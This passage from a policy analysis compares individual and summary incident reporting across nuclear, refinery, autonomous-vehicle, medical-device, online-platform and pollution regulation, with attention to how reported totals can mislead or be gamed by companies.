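Other signs were clearer. Boric acid and rust were clogging the filters of the radiation monitors, and by late 2001 staff were changing them every other day instead of once a month. Photographs taken in 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. A count of filter changes would have given a clear warning, but nobody designing a national set of indicators would have thought to include it.

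In 2001, operators at Oconee in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor lid, and the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors about theirs. This detailed information about one plant led to the inspection and the discovery at Davis-Besse. The inspection was delayed because Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, gave assurances about its past inspections and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. FirstEnergy later agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had misled the regulator. Its written assurances were less reliable than the indicators, which were at least accurate about what they measured.

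BP's falling injury figures were similarly falsely reassuring before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found more direct warnings in the refinery's history. The stack that released the fuel vapour in 2005 had already released flammable material in eight serious incidents. These incidents didn't raise the injury rate, because it counts only people who get hurt.

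The eight releases were near misses, and a different total would have included them. The board recommended new indicators for this kind of hazard. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, published a standard under which companies count significant leaks and releases whether or not anyone is injured. This is still aggregate reporting, but the total is plausibly connected with explosions. Such a count would not have helped much at Davis-Besse, where the dangerous leak was slow and small.

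### Failures are a biased sample

These cases cannot show how often aggregate data fail, because people studied them only after something had gone wrong. A defect that a manufacturer fixed early because of a rising count would not have led to a congressional hearing. Most early warning counts are confidential, so outsiders would probably never learn that a count had prompted the repair.

Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the recalled GM vehicles before February 2014, and most did not describe the switch. To judge the panel's decision fairly, one would need to know how many other proposals with equally strong evidence concerned cars with no defect. In 2013 the agency considered 56 proposals to investigate light vehicles and turned down 32, but the auditors did not establish how many of those vehicles were dangerous.

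The independent panel on the Texas City explosion, led by former secretary of state James Baker, partly avoided this problem. It examined all five of BP's US refineries, including four that had not exploded, and found serious weaknesses in process safety at every one. The gap between injury figures and explosion risk therefore extended beyond Texas City, though five refineries under one management are a narrow sample.

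Cases where early warning data led to a recall are harder to trace. Friedman told Congress that NHTSA had opened 980 investigations since 2004 and that they had led to 1,299 recalls, but he did not say how many began with early warning data. The best candidate in the GM record involves the same car, the Cobalt. NHTSA staff prepared three proposals about the Cobalt and Ion, covering electric power steering and air bag failures, and early warning referrals supported all three. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cobalt's steering in January 2010, and GM announced a recall of about 1.3 million cars that March.

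The counts may have helped prompt that recall. But early warning referrals can also draw on field reports and on individual records of deaths and injuries, and drivers had sent NHTSA more than a thousand complaints about the steering. A loss of power steering is also easier to recognise than the ignition defect, because the driver notices it at once and knows which part has failed.

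## What California's disengagement reports measured

NHTSA keeps most early warning counts confidential, so outsiders can rarely check whether the counts rise and fall with danger. California published its yearly disengagement reports on self-driving test cars, and researchers have compared them across companies and with crash records. They found that disengagement rates differed enormously between companies and fell over time at some of them, but they found no reliable link between disengagements and crashes.

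### What companies had to report

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, required companies to report each time autonomous mode ended because of a detected failure in the technology, or because safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. In a car with no driver, a disengagement counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

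For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, the conditions, the cause in plain language, and who or what had ended autonomous mode. It also reported how many miles each car drove autonomously each month. The reporting year ran from 1 December to 30 November, and reports were due on 1 January. A disengagement on 1 December 2024 therefore did not have to reach the DMV until 13 months later. New permit holders could take longer, because their first report ran to November of the year after they got the permit.

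The reports covered only tests on California's public roads. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), companies did not have to include tests in other states, on private roads or in simulation. They could also leave out systems that need constant human supervision, which are those below Level 3 on the industry's automation scale.

A larger gap opened when a company moved from testing to commercial service. Companies need a deployment permit to charge passengers, and they did not have to report disengagements when driving under one. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers, according to the California State Assembly. All companies together logged more than 9 million test miles in the final reporting year, which ended in November 2025. By then, most self-driving in California probably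 took place outside the reports. Nearly half of the test miles were driverless, with no test driver on board to take over.

### Which takeovers counted

Companies had to judge whether safety had required a takeover, and test drivers take over for many other reasons, such as an uncomfortable ride. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) described Google's approach in the first reports, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. Google's drivers took over as often as they felt necessary, but the company reported only the 69 takeovers that it thought safety had required. Using a simulator, Google estimated that the car would have hit something in 13 of these cases if the driver had not stepped in. Google considered the other 56 safety-critical for other reasons, such as misreading traffic lights or failing to give way to pedestrians.

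This gave the public more information than a total of 69 would have, but Google still decided which takeovers to include. Suppose two companies each have 500 takeovers in 100,000 miles. If one reports all 500 and the other reports only the 50 it thinks were necessary, the first will publish a figure of 200 miles per disengagement and the second 2,000, even if their cars are identical.

The share of disengagements that drivers initiated varied widely. It was more than 80% across the reports for 2014 to 2019, according to *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, published by the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA. But drivers initiated only 240 of the 842 disengagements that Mercedes-Benz had in 1,087 miles in one set of reports, according to an article reposted by the US non-profit Consumer Watchdog. Tesla claimed no disengagements in its first report and gave no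 other data.

### Where companies tested

A company could also improve its figures by testing on easier roads. Consumer Watchdog cited a warning from Pete Bigelow of *Car and Driver* that one company's low number might come from driving on empty highways. Suppose a fleet disengages once every 2,000 miles on city streets and once every 20,000 miles on freeways. If the company moves most of its testing to freeways in the second year, its overall disengagement rate falls even though its software hasn't changed.

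| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Street miles | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Freeway miles | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Disengagements on streets | 40 | 10 |
| Disengagements on freeways | 1 | 4 |
| Miles per disengagement, all roads | 2,439 | 7,143 |

The headline figure nearly triples even though the cars are no better on either kind of road. California's reports listed the road type for each disengagement, so a reader could see that disengagements on streets had dropped from 40 to 10. But companies reported miles by vehicle and month, not by road type, so the reader could not tell whether the cars had improved on streets or had just driven there less.

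### What researchers found

In the first reports, Google averaged about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Mercedes-Benz averaged about 980, nearly 900 times as many. Google also drove 92% of the 460,097 miles that Dixit and colleagues studied, so any overall average depended heavily on Google's mileage.

*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) used reports from 2014 to 2017 on 144 vehicles, which drove 1,116,605 miles with 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. The average was one disengagement every 210 miles, which is far from the rate for either Google (about one every 900 miles) or Mercedes-Benz (about one a mile).

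Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, analysed trends, the average mileage before a failure, and what triggered each disengagement. They also identified several shortcomings in the rules. The DMV set no categories for causes. As *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) explains, each group of researchers therefore sorted the companies' descriptions in its own way, which makes their figures for "software" or "driver" causes hard to compare.

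According to the same review, Banerjee and colleagues and Favarò and colleagues both found a positive correlation between cumulative disengagements and cumulative miles. This is weak evidence because neither running total can fall. Dixit and colleagues' correlation of 0.98 between cumulative accidents and cumulative miles has the same problem. Their correlation between monthly accidents and monthly miles was 0.73 across all companies, but only 0.49 for Google alone (p = 0.065, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance).

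Differences between companies may also explain why Dixit and colleagues found more manual disengagements per mile in months with more automatic ones (a correlation of 0.73). They suggested that drivers who saw the system fail trusted it less and took over more often. That is plausible, but the data came from only Google and Mercedes-Benz, whose rates were so far apart that combining them could produce a high correlation even if the two kinds of disengagement were unrelated within each company.

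After a system failure, drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to take control at Google and 0.84 seconds at Mercedes-Benz. The averages were probably this close because reaction time depends mainly on the person, and both companies used trained test drivers. Other companies reported only that the time was under a second, which was too vague to analyse. Researchers could use reaction times only from the 2015 to 2017 reports.

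Trends within a company are also more informative than comparisons between companies, provided the company keeps the same definitions and roads. Google's rate fell to about 0.18 disengagements per 1,000 miles by the end of the first reporting period. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) used each vehicle's monthly miles to study the two years to November 2019. Waymo, formerly Google's project, and Cruise had each driven more than a million miles, with about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a million miles produces about 100 disengagements, enough that a halving of a company's rate would be unlikely to be due to chance.

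Even a real fall in disengagements might not mean better software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that drivers may take over less often as they come to trust a car, and that a company can change the threshold at which the car disengages by itself. DEKRA reports that as companies gained experience, system-initiated disengagements fell while manual ones rose slightly, which gives some reason to think that trust was not the whole explanation. But a higher threshold for automatic disengagement could produce the same pattern, since drivers would have to catch problems that the car no longer flagged.

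### Disengagements and crashes

A rough comparison from the first reports suggests that crashes were not proportional to disengagements. Google had nine accidents, or one every 47,148 miles. If Mercedes-Benz's crash rate had been higher than Google's by the same factor as its disengagement rate, it would have crashed about once every 53 miles. Mercedes-Benz recorded reaction times for 487 system failures, so it must have driven roughly 500 miles or more. At that rate it would have had about nine crashes, but it reported none.

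Later data also suggest that the relationship between disengagements and accidents is unstable. Banerjee and colleagues' figures come to 127 disengagements per accident. According to the literature review in *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, Boggs and colleagues studied 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes, or about 1,290 disengagements per crash. New companies or looser counting would explain this tenfold change more easily than a sudden improvement in what happens after a takeover. DEKRA reported that disengagements did not increase the risk of accidents.

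Disengagements are still relevant to safety despite these results. When a driver takes over in time, the company records a disengagement instead of a crash, so a dangerous system with alert test drivers could have many disengagements and few crashes. Google's 13 simulated collisions are more relevant than its nine actual accidents to how its cars would have performed without test drivers. If the simulations were right, those collisions would have more than doubled its accident total. By the companies' accounts, the other driver was at fault in all nine accidents, so the total revealed little about the mistakes the software would have made unsupervised.

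### Why the DMV ended the reports

Manufacturers opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting. They told the California DMV that drivers often take over for routine reasons, and that other measures were more directly related to safety. The DMV agreed and removed the requirement, explaining that the old rule had covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary ones.

The old definition covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required. Routine takeovers were in the data only because some companies interpreted it broadly or chose to report more than they had to. The DMV removed safety-related takeovers from the definition, although it could have addressed the objection by defining them more precisely.

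Consumer Watchdog had defended the reports as "a window into the state of self-driving technology", according to Automotive Testing Technology International. John Simpson of the group said that other states did not require similar reports. California's were therefore the only public record of how far each company's cars had driven in tests and how often they had needed help. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) also used the reports, beginning its work on self-driving crashes with a study of California's disengagements.

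When the DMV published the last reports, it warned that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". That is a good reason not to rank companies by miles per disengagement, but the public could still use the reports to follow one company over time. The argument about public exposure data is also stronger for mileage than for disengagement counts, and the DMV kept the mileage figures. Neither the old section on disengagements nor the new reporting sections require the DMV to publish the data it receives, so the data's value to outsiders depends on whether the DMV keeps publishing it.

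### What replaced them

The California DMV adopted four new reports in April 2026. The table summarises the requirements in the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Report | Testing permits | Deployment permits | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly, for tests with a driver | Quarterly, for Level 3 cars | Date, time, coordinates, cause and a plain-language description |
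| Immobilisations | Monthly, for driverless tests | Quarterly, for Level 4 and 5 cars | Date, time, coordinates, vehicle, minutes stopped, how it was moved and whether it blocked emergency services |
| Miles travelled | Monthly, for all tests | Quarterly, for all cars | Autonomous miles for each vehicle |
| Hard braking | Monthly, for all tests | None | Date, time, coordinates, vehicle, object, distance, closing speed, speed lost and peak braking |

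A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the car from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies testing with a driver report these failures when the driver takes over in response. An immobilisation happens when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either at the scene or remotely.

Several of these filings are batched event reports, because companies must submit a record of each event, although the regulations call them summaries. Test data on failures, immobilisations and miles are due around the middle of the following month, and braking data by the 30th. The average reporting lag for a system failure during testing is therefore about a month, compared with seven months for a disengagement under the old schedule.

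Deployment reports are due on the last day of March, June, September and December. The rule is unclear about whether a report covers the quarter that ends that day or the previous one. If it covers the previous quarter, an event on 1 January might not reach the DMV until the end of June. For privately owned cars in non-commercial use, manufacturers can leave out the date, location and vehicle number, which makes the data much closer to a plain count.

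A company must report hard braking when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second. A car that slows from 40 to 30 mph at 6 metres per second squared brakes for about three-quarters of a second, so it meets the test.

The rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. The DMV reasoned that unexpected braking is more dangerous on faster roads and that counting harmless manoeuvres could mislead the public. According to the State Assembly, 58% of self-driving crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, which sudden braking can cause. However, all the crashes that Dixit and colleagues examined happened at low speed near intersections on city streets. Some of those streets may have had limits of 35 mph or more,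 but the threshold probably excludes many of the places where data on braking would be useful.

The change also appears to leave about nine months without regular reports on either takeovers or system failures. The last disengagement reports ended on 30 November 2025, and the new testing requirements did not apply until around late August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect. Companies never had to file both kinds of report at once, so a new system failure rate cannot be compared directly with an old disengagement rate. The new rules may change again. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, reports that the Teamsters union has vowed to take legal action and that leading politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

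### What companies can still game

The new rules deal best with two of the common ways to make a total look better, late entries and missing reports. Each record from a test has a date and time, so a company would have to make a false statement to move an event into another month. Companies must also file a report when nothing happened, so the DMV can tell a claimed zero from a missing filing. Under the old rules the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now also restrict a company's fleet size, hours or area of operation.

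Companies have less room to narrow the definition of hard braking because the thresholds are numerical and the car's data can show when it crosses them. A company could still adjust its software to stay just below them. For example, two 0.4-second bursts of braking at 6 metres per second squared reduce the speed by 4.8 metres per second, but neither lasts long enough to count. This is probably a smaller problem than choices about classification, because designing brakes this way would be risky and the DMV could investigate a company it suspected of doing so.

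The definition of a system failure leaves companies more discretion. They must report failures whatever their simulations predict, so they cannot omit one because the car would have avoided a crash anyway. But if every component works as designed and the software misjudges a pedestrian's path, a company could argue that this was a poor decision, not a malfunction, and leave out the driver's takeover. The old rule covered such a takeover if safety required it. The DMV could answer that the new definition includes degraded performance and that its list of causes includes the actions of other road users. Until the DMV settles such cases, two companies may count the same problem differently.

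Companies also choose which cause to report for each system failure, so they can still report a software problem as a traffic problem. The written description makes this harder to hide. The DMV can also ask for sensor data from the 30 seconds before the event, which is a strong check if staff use it, but NHTSA's experience with early warning data shows that a regulator may rarely request the details behind a filing.

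A car that blocks a lane for half an hour and then drives away by itself does not count as an immobilisation, because nobody had to retrieve or drive it. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The State Assembly reports that the cars eventually completed their trips.

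It is less clear whether an immobilisation counts when a remote assistant, who advises the car but does not drive it, gets it moving again. The definition mentions only remote drivers, but the reporting form has an option for cars that moved after a remote assistant's command. If these cases do not count, a company could reduce its count by relying on assistants. For deployed cars, the duty to report also begins only after the company receives notice of an immobilisation, so the company has some reason not to look for those nobody reports.

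The new rules do little to account for easier driving. Companies report miles by vehicle and permit, but not by type of road. If a fleet moves more of its driving to roads with limits below 35 mph, where hard braking is not reportable, its reported events per mile will fall even if its cars brake hard just as often on the faster roads. Each event's coordinates show where it happened, but not how many miles the fleet drove there. The DMV could correct for this if companies separately reported their mileage on roads with limits below 35 mph.

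## Programmes that switched between individual and summary reports

California's old and new reports never overlapped, but other programmes allow a closer comparison of formats. The FDA moved millions of medical device reports out of individual filing and later moved some of them back. The European Union requires large online platforms to report each content moderation decision and also publish periodic totals. In both cases, the same companies and products appear under both formats. However, the device programmes changed other rules at the same time, so the effect of format is harder to isolate there.

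### Why the FDA allowed summaries

The FDA began its alternative summary reporting programme in 1997. After scandals over under-reporting led to criminal penalties for device companies, the agency began receiving thousands of injury and malfunction reports a month, with about 15 staff to review them. Larry Kessler, the former FDA official who proposed the programme, recalled in KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* that many reports were so similar that reading them individually was "mind-numbing".

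A manufacturer could ask the FDA to exempt particular events on a particular device from individual reporting. If the FDA agreed, the manufacturer sent it a spreadsheet instead, usually every quarter. Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, wrote in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the agency had granted 108 exemptions, all for well-known events.

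Companies at first grouped events by device model. From October 1999, under the rules in FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2000), they had to give each event its own line. Each line included the company's complaint number, the model, the date the company learned of the event, and whether it was a death, an injury or a malfunction. It also included codes for the fault, the harm to the patient and the result of any examination of the device. Despite the programme's name, these were batches of individual event reports, with codes in place of a written account. The FDA could use the complaint number to ask for a full report on any event.

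The exemptions did not cover deaths, except some involving mechanical heart valves that had been in place for at least five years. Companies also had to file individual reports of fires, explosions, any single failure that seriously injured several people, and events they considered unusual. Keeping a new kind of failure from going unnoticed in the spreadsheet therefore depended mainly on the company's own judgement. The FDA found ineligible events in the summaries and revoked some exemptions when companies kept including them.

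Summary filing also added delay. A manufacturer normally had 30 days to report a malfunction. Under an exemption, the deadline was a month after the end of the quarter in which the individual report would have been due. A company that learned of a malfunction on 2 December could therefore wait 149 days, until 30 April. If it was still missing some of the required codes, it could delay reporting the event for another quarter.

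### What the public saw of stapler failures

Doctors and researchers search the FDA's public database, MAUDE, for signs of trouble with a device. It includes individual reports but did not include the summaries. Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, were an early candidate for the programme because they malfunctioned so often. FDA officials expected them to qualify in early 2001, according to The Gray Sheet's *CDRH To Start New Year By Expanding Alternative Summary Reporting*. Most malfunctions are minor, but a stapler that cuts a large blood vessel without sealing it can cause a patient to bleed to death.

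In 2016, the public database, MAUDE, received 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, while the summary channel received nearly 10,000. A surgeon who searched MAUDE for staplers would have found less than 1% of that year's stapler reports.

This comparison exaggerates the gap, because companies also filed public reports under "staples", which experts regarded as another name for the same problem. ECRI's *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers* cites an FDA total of 109,997 reports for staplers and staples since 2011. More than 56,000 of these were in the summary channel, according to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*. The public could therefore see nearly half of the reports if they knew to search under both names.

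Of more than 41,000 individual stapler reports up to March 2018, over 9,000, or about 22%, involved serious injuries, according to Becker's Spine Review. For individual and summary reports combined, up to the end of that year, the share was 10%. The public database, which held only the individual reports, therefore made staplers seem to fail about half as often as companies had reported, but made each failure seem about twice as likely to involve a serious injury.

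Medtronic, the market leader, used the exemption until July 2017. Its public reports of staple malfunctions and injuries rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. The 2016 summaries contained nearly 10,000 stapler reports, about enough to account for the rise, and Ethicon, the other major maker, said it had not used exemptions. The years and product names do not match exactly, but most likely the devices failed about as often as before and the reports moved from one database to the other, so the elevenfold rise in the public count was probably a poor measure of the change in safety.

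### Summarising and secrecy

Kaiser Health News, now KFF Health News, revealed in March 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the programme's summaries since 2016. Robert Califf, who had led the FDA until 2017, said he had never heard of the programme. Neither had the device specialists at ECRI, a non-profit that advises hospitals on medical technology. After a stapler locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski had searched MAUDE and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

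The FDA ended the programme that June and revoked the last 13 exemptions, which covered dental implants, implanted defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes. It also released the old records, which contained 5.7 million incidents (Lupkin, 2019, *Five things found in the FDA's hidden device database*).

Doctors did not know about the stapler reports because the FDA had not published them, a decision separate from allowing summaries. According to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the summaries stayed out of MAUDE because their format was incompatible with it. But in 2019 the agency posted them on its website as spreadsheet files, which it could presumably have done years earlier. From 2017 it had required companies to file a public companion report giving the number of events in each summary.

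Other exemptions hid even the number of events from anyone counting reports in MAUDE, because one report could cover many injuries. Makers of pelvic mesh could file one public "injury" report and attach a spreadsheet, which the FDA did not publish, listing as many as 1,175 injuries that patients had alleged in lawsuits. The maker of the da Vinci surgical robot used a single report to cover about 1,400.

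It is harder to say whether the summary format made the FDA itself less alert. The summaries gave the agency a line for every event, and its staff could use them. S. Lori Brown, then an FDA official, published an analysis in 2004 that found more than 5,100 stapler reports in the first 28 months of summary filing. The agency also received individual reports of deaths, including 412 involving staplers or staples from 2011 to 2018. Yet staplers stayed in the lowest risk class, along with tongue depressors, and the FDA began reviewing their safety only around the time of the press investigation. It reclassified them in October 2021.

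The FDA already had the data, so publicity is the more likely reason for the change. The format may still have contributed to the delay, because a reviewer reading only codes might not see that a routine misfire had nearly killed someone. But the delay doesn't prove that the agency overlooked an obvious danger, since the advisers who recommended stricter regulation in 2019 also concluded that the benefits of staplers strongly outweighed the risks.

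### The quarterly malfunction summaries

The programme's successor, which began in 2018, is more open but keeps less detail. The FDA receives a total and a short narrative for each problem code on a model, rather than a line for each event, and publishes both in MAUDE. If a company receives 280 reports of battery failure and 20 of a faulty display on one model of pump, it can send two summaries instead of 300 individual reports.

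The FDA's reporting cells are much narrower than NHTSA's. Its 2025 list has 885 device problem codes, compared with NHTSA's 25 categories for all car problems. A new type of display fault would be easier to notice among 20 reports than among 300. But if three of the 280 batteries had smoked before they failed, the FDA would depend on the company to mention it in the narrative or give those cases a different code.

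The old exemptions allowed companies to summarise serious injuries, which they must now report individually. But a manufacturer of an eligible type of device no longer has to apply or even notify the agency before it starts summarising malfunctions. More than 5,600 types qualified initially, including cardiac stents, leadless pacemakers and mechanical heart valves. A malfunction in devices like these can still be a serious near miss when it harms nobody.

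The FDA can demand individual reports when it needs them to address a public health problem. A company that misses the schedule or uses the wrong format must also return to individual reports for the malfunctions concerned. This penalty is useful because it removes the saving that made summaries attractive.

In its 2024 notice, the FDA said it believed that, for eligible devices, quarterly summaries are "as effective as" individual reports for identifying safety concerns. It had tested the idea in a pilot planned to last six months and include up to nine companies, according to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff. Shuren wrote that the pilot had shown the programme's value to public health, but neither his statement nor the FDA's page on the programme gives the number of problems reviewers found or missed, or the hours they saved.

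A pilot of that size could test the paperwork but would reveal little about missed defects. If each company had a new, serious defect once every five years, nine companies together would have about one in six months, and reviewers could easily have seen none.

The summaries have not stopped the public database from growing either. It has 1.05 million device records for 2018 and 2.89 million for 2025. The number might have grown faster without summaries, and a single record can now represent hundreds of malfunctions, so it is difficult to judge from the size of the database how much work the programme saves or how often devices fail.

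The FDA could learn more by comparing how long it took to act after the first reports of a defect, before and after 2018, for both eligible and ineligible devices. That comparison could be biased because the agency chose which device types were eligible. If it picked devices whose failures it already understood, summary reporting would look safer than it would be for other devices.

### Records and totals side by side

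The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to file both individual and summary reports, whereas the device programmes replaced one format with the other. When a platform removes or restricts content, it must send a record of the decision to a public database "without undue delay". It must also publish regular transparency reports with totals. Moderation decisions are not hazards, but comparing the two sets of filings can show whether a company's totals match its records.

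Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, made the first systematic comparison. They analysed all 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, starting in September 2023, and compared them with each platform's latest transparency report. The records and reports covered periods that only partly overlapped, and the reports did not all cover the same topics.

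X had the largest discrepancy. Its report gave about 2.05 million moderation actions in 54 days, or 38,000 a day, but it submitted only 466,400 records in 100 days, or fewer than 4,700 a day. The different dates are unlikely to explain an eightfold gap. X also reported using automation for 74% of its actions on accounts, but none of its records mentioned automation.

Some of the other discrepancies came from definitions. Facebook reported removing 94% of violating content automatically, but its records listed almost all decisions as only partly automated. The two agree if "automatic" includes partly automated decisions. Snapchat attributed several hundred notices in its records to "trusted flaggers", organisations that national authorities appoint to report illegal content, before any had been appointed. Snapchat had its own programme with the same name. A detailed record can therefore mislead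 as easily as a count if the company misunderstands what a field means.

Since July 2025, platforms have had to use common templates for their reports, with categories closer to the database's. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in this format. This time the records and totals both covered July to December 2025. The table compares the figures for actions that platforms took on their own initiative because content broke their terms.

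| Platform | Individual records | Periodic total | Total divided by records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 0.93 |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 1.05 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 1.09 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 29 |
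| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million | 0.99 |
| YouTube, other content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | About 180 |
| X | None | 20.87 million | Not applicable |

Different labels explain only part of this. Snapchat's database records included 1.76 million actions in response to notices of illegal content, but its report gave only 2,961. Snapchat may have labelled some actions as responses to notices in the records but as taken on its own initiative in the report. But it submitted only 2.45 million records of any kind, so relabelling could not account for most of its total of 19.8 million actions.

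Sources with matching totals can still differ in the details. YouTube's two counts for advertisements were within 2% of each other, but the share of decisions that involved automation differed widely between them. The difference was 1.5 on Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two proportions on a scale from 0 to about 3.14. Shares of 100% and 54%, for example, would differ by that much.

Individual records were sometimes delayed too. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually submitted theirs on the day of the decision, but the median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X. X also submitted nothing on 52 days of the half-year. Even so, a month is short compared with the wait for a half-yearly report, where a decision made on 1 July cannot appear until the period has ended.

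NHTSA's argument that a regulator can always add up individual records holds only if the regulator has all of them. YouTube's records on content other than advertisements add up to less than 1% of the actions in its own report. Trujillo and colleagues found that the records were generally less complete and less consistent than the totals. They could not establish which source was more accurate, because platforms supplied both. The gaps might reflect errors, different counting rules or separate teams, and comparing the two sources would not reveal an action missing from both.

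These gaps show that a legal duty to file each record does not ensure that companies file them all, but they are not evidence that totals are more accurate. Platforms have less obvious reason to hide moderation decisions than a carmaker has to hide defects, so faulty reporting systems may be enough to produce gaps this large.

Requiring both formats at least reveals the gaps between them. Because it has both figures, the European Commission can ask LinkedIn why it counted 4 million actions but recorded 150,000. Some errors are visible in the totals alone. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents, and X listed more English-speaking moderators than it had moderators. Trujillo and colleagues recommend checking each report automatically before publication, which would catch mistakes like X's. They also want clearer definitions of what counts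 as an automated decision, since automatic checks would not settle that.

### Monthly crash records

NHTSA has changed the timing of some crash reports without replacing them with summary totals. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving systems or driver assistance that controls both steering and speed under a driver's supervision. An amended version took effect in June 2025. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the amendment kept the order's basic structure but eased some reporting requirements.

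Companies must now report the most severe crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital, within five days. Less severe crashes are due by the 15th of the following month, which gives companies between 15 and 45 days to report them, or about a month on average. Each crash still has its own record, in keeping with NHTSA's preference for incident-level data on defects. The agency publishes these records monthly with confidential details removed.

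NHTSA estimates that about 110 companies will file some 9,574 reports a year, at around two hours each, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026). The total of 19,208 hours is 39% lower than the 31,319 hours under the version regulators previously approved.

Monthly filing probably accounts for little of that saving, because a crash report due on the 15th of next month takes about as long to write as one due this week. Other changes in the order reduce the number of reports. In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA said it had added a property damage threshold for reporting less severe crashes of self-driving cars. Companies also no longer have to file duplicate reports of a crash when they have nothing different to add, or update a report when they have learned nothing new.

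These changes make crash counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare. Suppose companies used to file 100 reports of minor crashes a month, of which 20 were duplicates and another 30 involved damage below the new threshold. With the same crashes, they would now file 50. NHTSA also changed how its charts identify self-driving crashes, and it found that companies had sometimes confused self-driving systems with driver assistance. An analyst with the individual records can remove some duplicates and correct some labels, but cannot recover crashes that companies no longer have to report.

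The amended order also ended the requirement to file a monthly report when there were no crashes. This saves some work but makes a missing report harder to spot. The FDA's old summary programme, by contrast, required a cover sheet even for a quarter with nothing to report. Such a check takes little work on a monthly schedule, because one short form can confirm that there were no crashes that month.

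## Reported totals compared with independent records

The EU's two sets of moderation figures both come from the platforms. Researchers studying pollution and workplace injuries have compared reported totals with evidence that companies do not fully control, such as air monitor readings and injured workers' compensation claims. They found large gaps, some of which could arise without anyone breaking a rule.

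### Toxic releases and air monitors

The Toxics Release Inventory is a US register of how many pounds of each listed chemical that industrial sites release every year. Congress ordered it in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed an estimated 2,000 people. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures, but the sites supply them, and many sites estimate their releases instead of measuring them. Reported releases fell by 45% from 1988 to 1995. Some researchers took this as evidence that companies pollute less when they have to publicly disclose their releases.

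*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations of the same chemicals at EPA monitors. Large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops at the monitors. That alone doesn't prove false reporting, because a monitor also picks up pollution from other sources. If a plant that produces 40% of the lead near a monitor halves its emissions, the concentration will fall by only 20%. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore had reason to add a second test, which looks for odd patterns in the reported numbers.

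### The digit test

In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, more numbers begin with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law gives the expected share that begin with digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in a data set should begin with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. For example, a quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate has to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much longer on numbers that begin with 1. The populations of the 3,142 US counties fit the law well. According to Brilliant's *Benford's Law*, 956 of them begin with 1 and 148 with 9.

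Suppose 1,000 plants report their emissions of a chemical. About 79 of the figures should begin with 5, with a standard deviation of 8.5. If many plants guess round numbers such as 500 or 5,000, perhaps 120 figures will begin with 5, nearly five standard deviations more than expected.

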